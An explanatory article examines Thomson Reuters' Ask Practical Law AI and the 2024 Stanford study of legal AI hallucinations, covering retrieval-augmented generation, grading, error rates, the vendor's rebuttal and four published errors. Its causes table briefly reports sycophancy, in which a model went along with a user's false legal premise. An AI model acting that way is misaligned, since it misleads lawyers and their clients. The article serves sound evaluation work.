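# Ask Practical Law AI and the 2024 Stanford Study of Legal AI Hallucinations

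## What Ask Practical Law AI is and what Thomson Reuters said about it

Ask Practical Law AI is a question-answering tool for lawyers that Thomson Reuters, the information company behind the legal database Westlaw, released in January 2024. A lawyer types a question in plain English, and the tool writes a short answer based on Practical Law, the company's library of how-to guides and templates, with links to the guides it used. In May 2024, researchers at Stanford and Yale released *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025), a study of the tool and its competitors that a journal published the following year. It reported that Ask Practical Law AI gave false or wrongly sourced answers to about one in six of the researchers' questions and incomplete answers to more than 60%. Thomson Reuters replied that the researchers had used the tool for a job it was never meant to do. Whether that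 reply is fair depends on what the tool does and what the company told lawyers to expect from it.

### Westlaw, Practical Law and the law itself

Lawyers use Westlaw to read primary law (court decisions, statutes and regulations) and Practical Law for advice on how to act on it. Practical Law's practice notes are how-to guides that a lawyer can read in 20 minutes or less, according to Thomson Reuters' *Practical Law features*. Its standard documents are template contracts and letters with drafting notes in the margins, and its checklists list the steps of a task in order. In Fox Business' *Thomson Reuters launches new AI tools for legal professionals*, David Wong, then the company's chief product officer, described Practical Law as "like a SparkNotes or Wikipedia of the law" and said Westlaw is for deep research into the details.

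Unlike a statute or a higher court's decision, a practice note does not bind a judge. It can still serve as persuasive authority, which a judge may follow but need not. Judges and litigants together have cited Practical Law in this way hundreds of times in recent years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Search & Summarize Practical Law provides an AI-driven shortcut to human wisdom*. More than 650 full-time attorney-editors, who average 12 to 14 years of earlier practice, write the notes. Around the time of the study, the company advertised over 90,000 resources in 17 practice areas. By November 2026, Thomson Reuters' *Practical Law* listed over 118,000 in the same number of areas.

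That library is large, but it covers only topics its editors chose to write about. A lawyer who wants to know what a judge held in a particular case may find nothing there, because no editor had a reason to write a guide to it.

### From question to answer

A language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text which words are likely to follow which. Likely wording isn't always true, so the program can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Magesh and colleagues mention a New York lawyer who faced sanctions after citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

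Thomson Reuters tried to address the problem by giving the language model source documents to work from. The user asks a question in plain language, without needing keywords or search codes. According to Thomson Reuters' *Practical Law now has generative AI*, the system then searches the whole Practical Law collection, selects the most relevant resources and has a language model summarize them. LawNext reported that this took 25 to 30 seconds at launch, though its reporter saw a demonstration with preloaded answers. Hovering over a footnote in the answer shows the supporting passage, and links lead to the full documents. The user could then ask up to seven follow-up questions.

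The tool also runs inside CoCounsel, the company's AI assistant, with a limit of five follow-ups within 24 hours. Thomson Reuters' *Skill* page for Ask Practical Law AI gives an example of a suitable request there, asking how a Massachusetts client should respond to a "93A demand letter", which opens a claim under the state's consumer protection statute. A practice note is a sensible place to look for an answer to a how-to question like this. Before the search begins, CoCounsel shows the source it has chosen, and the user can switch to AI-Assisted Research, the separate Westlaw tool that searches primary law.

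The tool is supposed to decline to answer if the library has nothing on the subject. Emily Colbert, who led product management for Practical Law, defended this in an interview with Legal Talk Network (2024). She argued that a customer who learns in 30 seconds that Practical Law has no resource on a topic is better off than one who searches for 30 minutes.

The tool is not designed to handle some other requests, even on topics it covers. According to Thomson Reuters' guide for Japanese customers, *Search & Summarize Practical Lawご利用ガイド*, it cannot work out an appeal deadline from the date of a judgment, predict what a budget will contain, count last year's car-industry mergers, draft a clause or find every document on a subject. Each country's library is also separate, so a user who sets the region to the United Kingdom gets an answer from British materials.

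### A question worked through

Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system first retrieves documents, and a language model then writes an answer based on them. Magesh and colleagues compare it to an open-book exam. One of the company's sample questions is "Is the waiver of consequential damages enforceable under New York law?" Consequential damages are the indirect losses from a broken contract, such as the profits a factory loses while it waits for a late machine. A waiver is a clause in which a party gives up the right to claim them.

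To retrieve passages, a typical system first turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then looks for passages with similar embeddings. Here it might find a New York practice note on limiting liability, a template supply contract with a drafting note on the clause, and a note about the same clause in New Jersey. The system gives the language model these passages and the question, and the model writes a paragraph or two with footnotes.

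Retrieval can fail before the model writes anything. Most retrieval systems measure how similar two texts are, and the New Jersey note may use almost the same words as the New York one. Magesh and colleagues stress that relevance in law also depends on place, date and special conditions, which can't be judged from similar wording. The right passage may also be missing from the library, so the system can fetch only a similar one.

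Good retrieval does not guarantee a good answer either. Suppose the New York note explains that courts usually enforce these waivers, but not for a party guilty of gross negligence. A summary that omits the exception will mislead the client it applies to, even though every link in the summary works. The model may also rely on its training. Magesh and colleagues point out that it may have been trained on far more text about a general rule than about the exception, and may stick to the general rule even when the retrieved text includes the exception. Or it may state the rule correctly but cite a document that does not support it, an error readers can catch only by opening the document.

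Case law is hard material for RAG because the answer to a question is often scattered across many opinions, which the system has to find and combine. Practical Law has an advantage here because its editors have already done the combining. The tool should therefore do well on subjects the editors have covered and have little to offer elsewhere.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well Thomson Reuters engineered the tool. Wong said only that the company built its systems on commercially available language models. Magesh and colleagues infer that AI-Assisted Research ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but they name no model for Ask Practical Law AI, and Thomson Reuters does not name one in its launch statement or help pages. The company also does not explain there how many passages the system retrieves, how it ranks them, or how poor a match has to be before the tool declines to answer, all of which affect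 the answers. Colbert said that the attorney-editors helped write the hidden instructions to the model, graded its output and advised when it was good enough to show to customers. Those grades would be the most useful evidence about the tool's accuracy, but Magesh and colleagues found that vendors had made their claims about hallucination without any empirical evidence.

### Launch, new name and sale in 2026

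Thomson Reuters added Ask Practical Law AI to the Dynamic Tool Set, an upgrade to Practical Law. The upgrade was introduced in July 2021 with five features for searching and comparing Practical Law's contents, as reported in Above the Law's *Practical Law Gets More Practical With New Dynamic Tool Set* (2021). On November 15, 2023, the day it launched AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters (2023) announced that generative AI would come to the Dynamic Tool Set in January 2024. Thomson Reuters (2024) announced the release of Ask Practical Law AI on January 24, 2024, for customers in the United States first. It was a paid add-on, and LawNext reported that buyers also needed the Dynamic Tool Set.

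The company later renamed the tool Search & Summarize Practical Law. It did so between mid-2024, when Colbert used the old name in her reply to the Stanford study, and April 2025, when the new name appeared in a sponsored article in Above the Law (2025). One reseller's listing, SoftwareOne's *Practical Law*, still uses both names for the tool in the same paragraph.

Thomson Reuters (2025) announced a trial version of a newer product, Deep Research on Practical Law, in October 2025. Deep Research plans a series of searches and writes a report, while Ask Practical Law AI gives a quick summary. It launched in the UK in January 2026, according to Artificial Lawyer's *TR Rolls Out Deep Research in UK + Tabular Review in US* (2026). Thomson Reuters (2026) announced the US version on February 26.

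According to Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel plans for legal professionals*, US customers in late 2026 can buy the Dynamic Tool Set bundled with CoCounsel Essentials, a package of drafting and document-review tools, or as part of the larger CoCounsel Legal. It is less clear whether the set still includes Search & Summarize. The company's US list of Practical Law features now includes Deep Research but not Search & Summarize, while Legaltech Hub's trade directory entry *CoCounsel Essentials* lists Search & Summarize as a US feature. Thomson Reuters' *Practical Law Global Features* lists both for customers outside the US.

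The tool may have changed along with its name. In 2024 it drew only on Practical Law. On its *Skill* page for the renamed version, Thomson Reuters says the tool is also "tethered" to Westlaw's primary authorities, but higher up the same page the company mentions only Practical Law's resources. If the renamed version does draw on Westlaw, it has access to cases and statutes that the one in the Stanford study lacked, and the 2024 error rates are a poor guide to its accuracy.

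### What the company promised and what it warned

Kristin Delaney, the director of product management for Practical Law, made the main case for the tool in Thomson Reuters' *Introducing Search & Summarize Practical Law*. She said everyone has heard of generative AI that "just makes things up", which does not work for lawyers because they have to trust what they are given. She said all of this tool's responses are based on Practical Law's expert resources. The company added that users will be told when the library cannot answer a question, such as one about divorce, but that this "isn't common" given the breadth of the collection. The page now uses the tool's new name, but Magesh and colleagues quote the same text from 2024, so lawyers could read these claims when the tool was new.

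Most of Thomson Reuters's statements concern sources. The company promised that the system would search a particular library written by qualified lawyers, and that each answer would link to the documents behind it. Customers can check such promises by clicking the links, and in the Japanese guide the company guarantees that all citations and links are valid. But the New York example shows how an answer could meet all these conditions and still be wrong.

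Delaney's colleagues went further, claiming that a search "only returns information from the universe of Practical Law". Limiting the search to one library controls what the model receives, but what the model learned in training can still affect the answer. The words "grounded" and "validated", both in the launch statement, are similarly ambiguous. A summary drawn from a practice note is not validated until somebody compares the two.

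Other statements were about truth. In its article on the tool as a "shortcut to human wisdom", the company told lawyers that Practical Law tools "will never make up an answer" and that "you can rely on the accuracy of the information" because it comes from trusted content. To Canadian customers, in Thomson Reuters' *Canada* article on the same theme, it described a closed set of data "ensuring a high level of accuracy". The weak point is the word "because". Good sources make a good answer more likely, but the model still has to summarize them faithfully, and a refusal protects the user only when the system recognizes that it has found nothing suitable. (Both articles use the new name. They may date from after the study, though the company has relabeled older text before.)

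Colbert wrote in Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial Legal Products and Their Intended Use* that the tool's homepage had carried a warning since the first release. Suffolk University's *Law Faculty Guide to Artificial Intelligence* has similar wording, saying that the tool can "occasionally produce inaccuracies" and that lawyers should use it together with additional research. Colbert had said much the same in her interview before the study came out, adding that for a lawyer who verifies the answers "the risk isn't there". Even the sales material recommends checking the answers. *AI Guide for Legal Professionals Foundational Overview* (2026), which Thomson Reuters published with the legal technology association ILTA, is blunter about generative AI in general and calls its accuracy limits "significant and well-documented".

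The phrases "occasionally produce inaccuracies" and "never make up an answer" are hard to reconcile unless making something up means only inventing it, such as citing a case that does not exist. The Stanford study defined hallucination more broadly, to also include ordinary legal errors and citations that do not support the text. Under the narrow meaning, the company's promise could be true even if the tool gave many wrong answers, but a lawyer reading the sales page had no particular reason to interpret it that way.

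The claim that unanswerable questions are uncommon is easier to test, although Thomson Reuters gave no figure. Wong told Fox Business that nobody would want a system that says "I don't know" half the time. How often Ask Practical Law AI says it depends heavily on the user. Someone who takes the tool for a general legal research assistant will reach a question it can't answer much sooner than a subscriber who already knows Practical Law and mostly asks about things it covers.

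## How the Stanford study tested the tool and how it scored

Magesh and colleagues set out to check whether legal AI tools avoided hallucinations, as vendors had promised. Varun Magesh and Faiz Surani were research fellows at RegLab, a Stanford group that studies regulation and governance, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI on Trial* (2024). Their co-authors were Matthew Dahl of Yale and Mirac Suzgun, Christopher Manning and Daniel Ho of Stanford. Between them, the six covered law, political science and computer science. The May 2024 version was a preprint, released before peer review, and the final version appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*.

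The researchers compared four systems. Thomson Reuters makes two of them, Ask Practical Law AI and AI-Assisted Research in Westlaw. The third, Lexis+ AI from rival LexisNexis, searches cases and statutes as well as practical guides. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4, served as a comparison and answered from its training alone. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. That instruction discourages refusals, so it partly explains how often GPT-4 answered.

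### The 202 questions

The researchers preregistered the study on March 22, 2024, publishing their questions before running them so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. They had already tried one of the questions, about abortion law. After registration, they reworded 15 questions, mostly to make clear that they concerned a federal court. Without those 15, Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate drops from 17% to 15%.

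The largest group has 80 questions on general legal research. Twenty come from practice bar exams, and 20 ask for a well-known rule, such as the four factors that decide whether copying a work is fair use. Another 20 ask how one Supreme Court decision treated another that it cites. Ten ask for the meaning of a legal doctrine, and the last ten repeat those doctrine questions with an irrelevant passage pasted in front.

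The answers to seventy questions depend on place or time. One is whether the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers in the Sixth Circuit to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. A circuit is the region covered by one federal appeals court. These courts sometimes disagree, so an answer that is correct in one circuit can be wrong in another. Other questions in this group concern recent changes in the law, issues the Supreme Court decided between 2000 and 2019, and the procedural rules of particular trial courts.

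The user is mistaken about the law in 22 questions. One asks for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels. A good answer points out that no such case exists. The remaining 30 questions ask for simple facts, such as who wrote the majority opinion in *Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure*, a 1994 decision by a federal court in Massachusetts.

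The researchers pasted each question by hand into a new conversation, so that earlier questions could not influence the answer. They tested Ask Practical Law AI, Lexis+ AI and GPT-4 between March 22 and April 22, 2024. They tested AI-Assisted Research later, on May 23–27, because Thomson Reuters agreed to give them access only after the first version of the study came out, as LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported.

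### How the researchers graded the answers

People first graded every answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. An answer was correct if it was factually correct and relevant to the question, and incorrect if it contained any false statement, even an irrelevant one. It was a refusal if the system declined to answer or gave only irrelevant information.

The graders then checked the citations in the correct answers. An answer is grounded if its key statements cite sources that apply and support them. It is misgrounded if a key statement cites a source that does not apply or does not support it, and ungrounded if a key statement has no citation.

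These grades combine into three final labels. An accurate answer is both correct and grounded. A hallucinated answer is either incorrect or misgrounded. An incomplete answer is either a refusal or ungrounded. Magesh and colleagues illustrate the grades with the question of whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Grade | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognized the right | Correct, grounded | Accurate |
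| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 decision about police questioning | Correct, misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct, ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

Some of the grading rules are strict. One false remark makes an otherwise sound answer a hallucination, and a formal case citation is incorrect if the year is off by one. Other rules are lenient. A partly correct answer counts as correct if nothing in it is false, and a source also counts as support if it cites the applicable law. Ask Practical Law AI cites practice notes and not the law itself, so almost none of its answers could have been graded accurate without that last rule.

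The researchers made another allowance, which applied only to the 22 questions with a false premise. They counted a refusal as correct if it reported that the system found no relevant sources, since there was nothing to find. A bare refusal to discuss the topic still counted as a refusal. The allowance did little for Ask Practical Law AI, even though the tool often declines to answer. The researchers rated 20 of its 22 answers in this group incomplete and only one accurate. If all 20 had counted as accurate, its overall accuracy would have been about 30% instead of 20%.

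Grading the answers took judgment, so the researchers tested whether another person would assign the same labels. Three people had divided up the original grading. A fourth regraded a sample of 48 answers using only the written instructions, without seeing the earlier grades or discussing them. The final labels matched for 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%).

Two graders would sometimes agree even if they assigned labels at random. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

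kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the graders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The researchers report 0.77, which implies a chance agreement of about 37%: (0.854 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.77. They call this substantial agreement, and it is respectable for hand-graded legal work. Still, the fourth grader chose a different label for about one answer in seven, which is enough disagreement to make a gap of two or three points between systems meaningless, but not enough to explain a gap of 45 points.

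### The scores

The article's appendix gives the number of hallucinated and incomplete answers for each system. The rest of the 202 answers are accurate. Responsive answers are those that are not incomplete.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of responsive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
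| AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| GPT-4, without documents | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Published figures differ slightly, but none of the differences affects the ranking. Artificial Lawyer's *Problematic Stanford GenAI Study Takes Aim at Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis* (2024) quotes the first version of the study, which put Ask Practical Law AI's accuracy at 18%. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* gives 19%, as does the main text of the journal article. The figure rose to 20% after the researchers rechecked every answer they had labeled a hallucination. The journal article's text also reports that 62% of the tool's answers were incomplete, but the counts give 63%. For AI-Assisted Research, the journal article reports a hallucination rate of 33%, while Stanford HAI reports "more than 34%".

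Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI produced the same number of hallucinations, a rate of 17% for each. This rate is a share of all questions, including those a tool declined to answer, so equal rates don't mean the tools' answers are equally reliable. A tool that refused 99 questions out of 100 and got the last one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 1% despite giving no correct answers.

A lawyer who receives a responsive answer needs to know how often such answers are hallucinated. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to about 62 of every 100 questions. Of the 38 responsive answers, 17 were hallucinated, or about 45% (46% using the exact counts, 34 out of 74). The same calculation gives about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for AI-Assisted Research.

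By this measure, Ask Practical Law AI did no better than GPT-4 without any documents to search. It hallucinated on far fewer questions, but it also answered far fewer. Magesh and colleagues conclude that answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. They classed correct answers without citations as incomplete. Counting those as answers would somewhat lower every system's error rate.

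The researchers suggest that one reason for AI-Assisted Research's high hallucination rate is the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, because longer answers contain more statements that could be false. Length cannot explain Ask Practical Law AI's result, because its answers averaged 175 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

### How much chance could have affected the scores

Another set of 202 questions of the same kinds would have produced slightly different scores. A standard estimate of the margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

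1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of answers. For Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate, p is 0.17 and n is 202. The margin is about 5 percentage points, so the range is roughly 12% to 22%. Its accuracy could plausibly lie between 14% and 25%, still far below the 65% of Lexis+ AI.

The rate among responsive answers is less certain because there were only 74 of them. Its range is about 35% to 57%, compared with 14% to 27% for Lexis+ AI and 36% to 52% for AI-Assisted Research. The study therefore gives good evidence that Ask Practical Law AI's answers were less reliable than Lexis+ AI's, but it doesn't show which of the two Thomson Reuters tools did better on this measure. These ranges are rough, partly because ten of the questions repeat ten others with extra text.

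The tools also did not respond to the same questions. Ask Practical Law AI seems to have responded disproportionately to easy ones, which would favor it in the comparison with Lexis+ AI. About a quarter of its responsive answers were to the 20 questions about well-known rules, on which Lexis+ AI made no errors. Leaving those questions out raises Ask Practical Law AI's rate to 58% (32 out of 55) and that of Lexis+ AI to only 23% (34 out of 145).

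### Results by type of question

Ask Practical Law AI's performance varied enormously with the type of question:

| Group | Questions | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | 27 | 42 | 11 |
| Dependent on place or time | 70 | 10 | 42 | 18 |
| False premise | 22 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Factual recall | 30 | 2 | 24 | 4 |

The differences within the groups are even larger. Of Ask Practical Law AI's 40 accurate answers, 17 came from the 20 questions about well-known rules. GPT-4 answered 16 of the same questions accurately, and AI-Assisted Research answered 11. On the 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision treated another, all of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete. The researchers attribute its low response rate to its library, which lacks the court decisions that many of the questions ask about.

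A limited library explains incomplete answers more easily than it explains false ones. On the 19 questions where federal appeals courts disagree, Ask Practical Law AI gave 11 incomplete answers, seven hallucinated ones and one accurate one. It also hallucinated on nine of the 20 bar exam questions, as many as GPT-4. The researchers caution that these subgroups are too small for meaningful estimates of error, so the exact figures matter less than the broad contrast between rule questions and the rest.

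### Limits the researchers stated

Magesh and colleagues made the questions difficult on purpose. They argue that lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled, and that a hard test is a fair response to vendors who claimed to have solved hallucination. They say their hallucination rate does not estimate the rate across all the questions lawyers ask. Only the vendors know what those questions are, and the mix may change as lawyers learn what the tools do well.

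The mix of questions matters more for Ask Practical Law AI than for most tools. The tool would have been 85% accurate if the test had contained only questions about well-known rules, and about 5% accurate if the test had contained only questions about disagreements between appeals courts. A subscriber's own experience could fall almost anywhere between these figures, depending on what they ask. However, the researchers could show that hallucinations persist without using a typical mix of questions, as long as they found enough hallucinations on reasonable ones.

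The results describe the tools as they were in spring 2024. The researchers noticed answers changing during testing, particularly from Lexis+ AI, but could not tell whether the vendor or the maker of the underlying language model was responsible. A vendor could also correct the published errors without fixing their cause. The researchers released questions, answers and grades for others to inspect, but held back a random half of the dataset so that future tests could use questions the systems had not seen.

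The test used only 202 questions, fewer than some earlier evaluations of legal AI. The companies restrict access to their products, and LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated queries, so the researchers had to submit questions and check citations by hand. They acknowledge that their labels do not capture everything that makes a tool useful. For example, they counted a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, although a lawyer might still find the case a helpful place to start.

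## What the errors were, and whether the study tested the wrong product

In its first replies to the study, Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, but did not dispute particular grades. In a statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, the company said the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for primary law research, "which is not its intended use", and that AI-Assisted Research in Westlaw was "the right tool for this work".

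Colbert wrote in her post for Thomson Reuters that the tool finds and combines Practical Law's own guides, and that the company neither built nor intended it for research in cases and statutes. The company had designed it to decline questions unrelated to those guides, and she considered many of the study's questions unrelated. On this view, the low score mostly shows that the researchers asked about things the tool doesn't cover.

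Bob Ambrogi, the lawyer and journalist behind LawNext, agreed that the comparison was unfair, because it set LexisNexis's general research tool against a Thomson Reuters tool limited to how-to guides. He also noticed a quotation applied to the wrong product. In the first version of the study, the researchers quoted Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, as saying that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and used their results to challenge the claim. Dahn was describing AI-Assisted Research, which they had not yet tested. Magesh and colleagues attach the quotation to the right product in the revised version. Even LexisNexis (2024), whose tool came out ahead, conceded in its marketing that the researchers were "somewhat limited" in making a head-to-head comparison.

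Greg Lambert, chief knowledge services officer at the law firm Jackson Walker, tried one of the study's examples in Westlaw. The researchers had asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage decision, although she had joined the majority. The tool repeated the error and, according to Stanford HAI, attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright. Ginsburg did dissent in a 2013 copyright case about textbooks bought abroad, so the search may have found a guide that mentions it. When Lambert asked the Westlaw tool the same question, it correctly answered that she had not dissented.

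The Ginsburg answer is weak evidence for either side because the researchers asked the question as a trial before compiling the 202 questions, and it was not scored. On the scored questions with a false premise, the tool rarely hallucinated because it rarely answered. Lambert's single success cannot establish the Westlaw tool's error rate either. He did not think the choice of product invalidated the study. He told Artificial Lawyer that vendors had over-promised and that the study, despite its shortcomings, was "still pulling on a thread of truth".

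### Why the researchers used Practical Law

The researchers had wanted to test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Daniel Ho told LawNext that Thomson Reuters had not granted access despite three requests, which he said illustrated the study's point about the lack of transparency. At the time, the company sold the tool to law firms but did not generally offer it for teaching and research. It had released Ask Practical Law AI to academic accounts.

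The refusals explain the choice, but they don't make a library of how-to guides a fair substitute for a database of cases. Magesh and colleagues also reply that Thomson Reuters markets Practical Law for general legal research, and they quote its promise to "help attorneys deliver accurate answers quickly and confidently" in all major practice areas. They add that law schools treated the tool as part of Westlaw. Berkeley told its faculty that the tool was now available on Westlaw, and Yale described it as a Westlaw product. Practical Law's own home page had "Westlaw" in both its title and its web address.

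The marketing line is weaker evidence than the researchers suggest, because the same sentence says that Practical Law provides "know-how", which accurately describes practice notes. The listings are better evidence that users could be confused. A law student who found the tool on Westlaw saw a chat box that accepted plain-English questions, and could easily have assumed it would answer questions about cases.

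### Access and the Westlaw retest

The two sides disagree about when Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, its Westlaw tool. Colbert wrote that Stanford offered the company an advance reading of the study in the days before publication, and that the company then recommended the tool and provided access. Magesh and colleagues say that access came after the initial release, as does LawSites. The two accounts can differ by only a few days, because Stanford HAI announced the study on May 23, 2024, and the researchers started testing the tool the same day. By either account, they got access about a month after they had finished testing Ask Practical Law AI.

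The researchers finished testing Westlaw on May 27, and Stanford added the results to its announcement on May 30. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford HAI Tests Westlaw, But The GenAI Results Look Worse!* (2024) reported the update with some surprise, since the site had called the original study problematic. Colbert had written that she was confident a follow-up would be positive.

The retest partly supported Thomson Reuters. On the same 202 questions, AI-Assisted Research gave 45 more accurate answers than Ask Practical Law AI and 77 fewer incomplete ones, as one would expect if a small library had limited the Practical Law tool. But it also gave 32 more hallucinated answers. The two products differ in more than their libraries, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of library size. It does show that the results would still have been embarrassing for the company if the study had tested only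 the product it recommended.

### What a narrow library explains

The objection is strongest for the incomplete answers. One of the study's questions is how *Nassau Smelting & Refining Works v. United States*, a 1924 Supreme Court decision, treated a 1921 decision. There is little reason for a how-to library to cover that, so the tool's incomplete answers to all 20 questions of this kind are consistent with its design. A law firm choosing between vendors should therefore read the 63% rate of incomplete answers mainly as a measure of coverage.

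A narrow library may also explain some failed searches. One bar exam question asks whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss (a request to throw out a case at an early stage) in a wrongful death suit over a plane crash. The question was really about negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent litigation. Magesh and colleagues think this probably happened because the system did not work out the legal issue before searching. If so, a larger library might not have helped, because the search would still have matched the words "motion to dismiss". But a library written for practitioners may also have had little on the basic law of negligence.

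The false answers are harder to excuse, especially given Colbert's point about design. The tool gave 34 hallucinated answers to questions it could have declined. In each case, either the tool failed to refuse a question its library did not cover, or the library did cover the question and the tool failed at the job Thomson Reuters sold it for.

### The four published errors

The researchers published four of the tool's 34 hallucinated answers, with explanations. They chose them as illustrations, so the four are not a random sample.

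**Federal tort claims.** People can sue the US government only where it has waived its immunity. One waiver covers certain intentional wrongs by federal law enforcement officers. The tool's answer limited this waiver to officers acting to search, seize evidence or make arrests. But according to the Practical Law resource that the answer cites, the wrongful act "need not occur while the officer is searching, seizing, or arresting". The resource relies on *Millbrook v. United States*, a 2013 Supreme Court case brought by a federal prisoner who said that guards had assaulted him. A lawyer who trusted the tool would have told a client like Millbrook that he had no claim.

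**Firearms in the Fifth Circuit.** The tool answered that someone under a domestic violence restraining order can be prohibited from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The cited Practical Law article explains that federal law bans such people from possessing guns, but adds that the Fifth Circuit held this law unconstitutional in *United States v. Rahimi* (2023). The tool gave the general rule but omitted the exception, even though the question was about the one region where the exception applied.

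In June 2024, about two months after the test, the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's decision by eight votes to one. It upheld the ban for people whom a court has found to be a credible threat to someone's physical safety. The tool's answer is therefore closer to the law today than the researchers' correction, and the table of errors in the 2025 journal article does not mention the reversal. The grade was still fair for spring 2024, because a Texas lawyer needed to know then that the appeals court had struck down the ban, and the published answer does not mention that.

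**Dying declarations.** Courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside court that a party offers as proof of what they assert. One exception covers what someone who expects to die says about the cause. The tool's answer correctly noted that prosecutors commonly use the exception in homicide cases, but added that it "could theoretically apply to any case" that meets the conditions. The federal rule limits the exception to homicide prosecutions and civil cases, so it doesn't apply in a robbery trial. The researchers quote the rule but name no Practical Law page, so this error doesn't show whether the library had the correct answer. It is the mildest of the four errors because the rest of the explanation was mostly sound.

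The researchers asked when the undue burden standard applies in abortion cases. Courts used this standard to decide whether a state's restrictions on abortion before viability were constitutional, until the Supreme Court abandoned it in *Dobbs* in 2022. The tool presented the standard as current law and cited three Practical Law articles. All three discuss the reversal, and one has the words "After the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

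Those articles concern employers' health plans and employee assistance programs, so the search apparently found nothing better on constitutional law. A narrow library may explain that, but the articles still contained the information needed to correct the answer. Lexis+ AI made the same mistake in a trial run, even though it had the case law.

Three of the four answers, then, contradict the Practical Law pages they cite. The editors had stated the law correctly and the system had found their work, so adding cases and statutes to the library would not obviously have helped. The researchers could see which documents the system retrieved but not which passages it gave the model, so the model may never have received the sentence about *Millbrook* or *Rahimi*. In that case the mistake would be in retrieval rather than in how the model used the text, but Thomson Reuters was responsible for both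 steps.

The three contradictions also bear on the company's advice to check every answer. A lawyer could have caught each of them by reading the cited article carefully, but not by only confirming that the link led to a real Practical Law article.

### Causes of the false answers

Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the retrieved documents and assigned likely causes. An answer could have more than one cause, so the columns can add up to more than 100%.

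| Contributing cause | Ask Practical Law AI | Lexis+ AI | AI-Assisted Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error: the model drew a wrong conclusion from its material | 49% | 28% | 61% |
| Poor retrieval: the search missed the most relevant sources | 34% | 47% | 20% |
| Inapplicable authority: the source was for the wrong place, court or statute, or a court had overruled it | 34% | 38% | 23% |
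| Sycophancy: the model went along with the user's mistake | 3% | 6% | 0% |

A small library could plausibly lead to poor retrieval and inapplicable authority. Even if it caused every error of both kinds, and no answer had both, it would account for only 68% of Ask Practical Law AI's hallucinations. The researchers identified neither problem in at least 32% of them, or about 11 answers.

Poor retrieval also contributed to a smaller share of Ask Practical Law AI's hallucinations than of Lexis+ AI's, although Lexis+ AI had far more material to search. These figures rest on small numbers of answers (3% is a single answer) and on inferences about closed systems. But they fit the published examples, in which Ask Practical Law AI often had suitable material and still got the law wrong.

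### Questions closer to the library's subjects

A better test of the objection would use only questions that Practical Law can answer. Magesh and colleagues don't sort their questions that way, but their appendix gives counts for 15 kinds of question, which allow a rough version. Removing the 72 questions that most clearly call for a case database leaves 130. Those 72 ask how one decision treated another, contain a false premise, or ask for the author, year or citation of a case. A narrower set has only the 60 questions from the bar exam and on general rules and doctrines, and the narrowest has only the 20 on well-known rules.

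| Questions kept | Accurate | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of responsive answers | Same share for Lexis+ AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130, without the case-database questions | 28% | 22% | 44% | 19% |
| 60, on general law | 45% | 18% | 29% | 15% |
| 20, on well-known rules | 85% | 10% | 11% | 0% |

Accuracy rises as the questions get closer to textbook law, which supports Thomson Reuters's argument that the study tested the wrong product. But removing the case-database questions lowers the share of responsive answers that contain hallucinations only from 46% to 44%, because the tool had mostly declined those questions anyway. On general law questions the share is 29%, still about twice that of Lexis+ AI, though the margin of error is roughly 14 points because there were only 38 responsive answers.

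The company's case looks strongest on the questions about well-known rules. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on two of those 20 questions, while AI-Assisted Research, supposedly the right tool for the study, hallucinated on nine.

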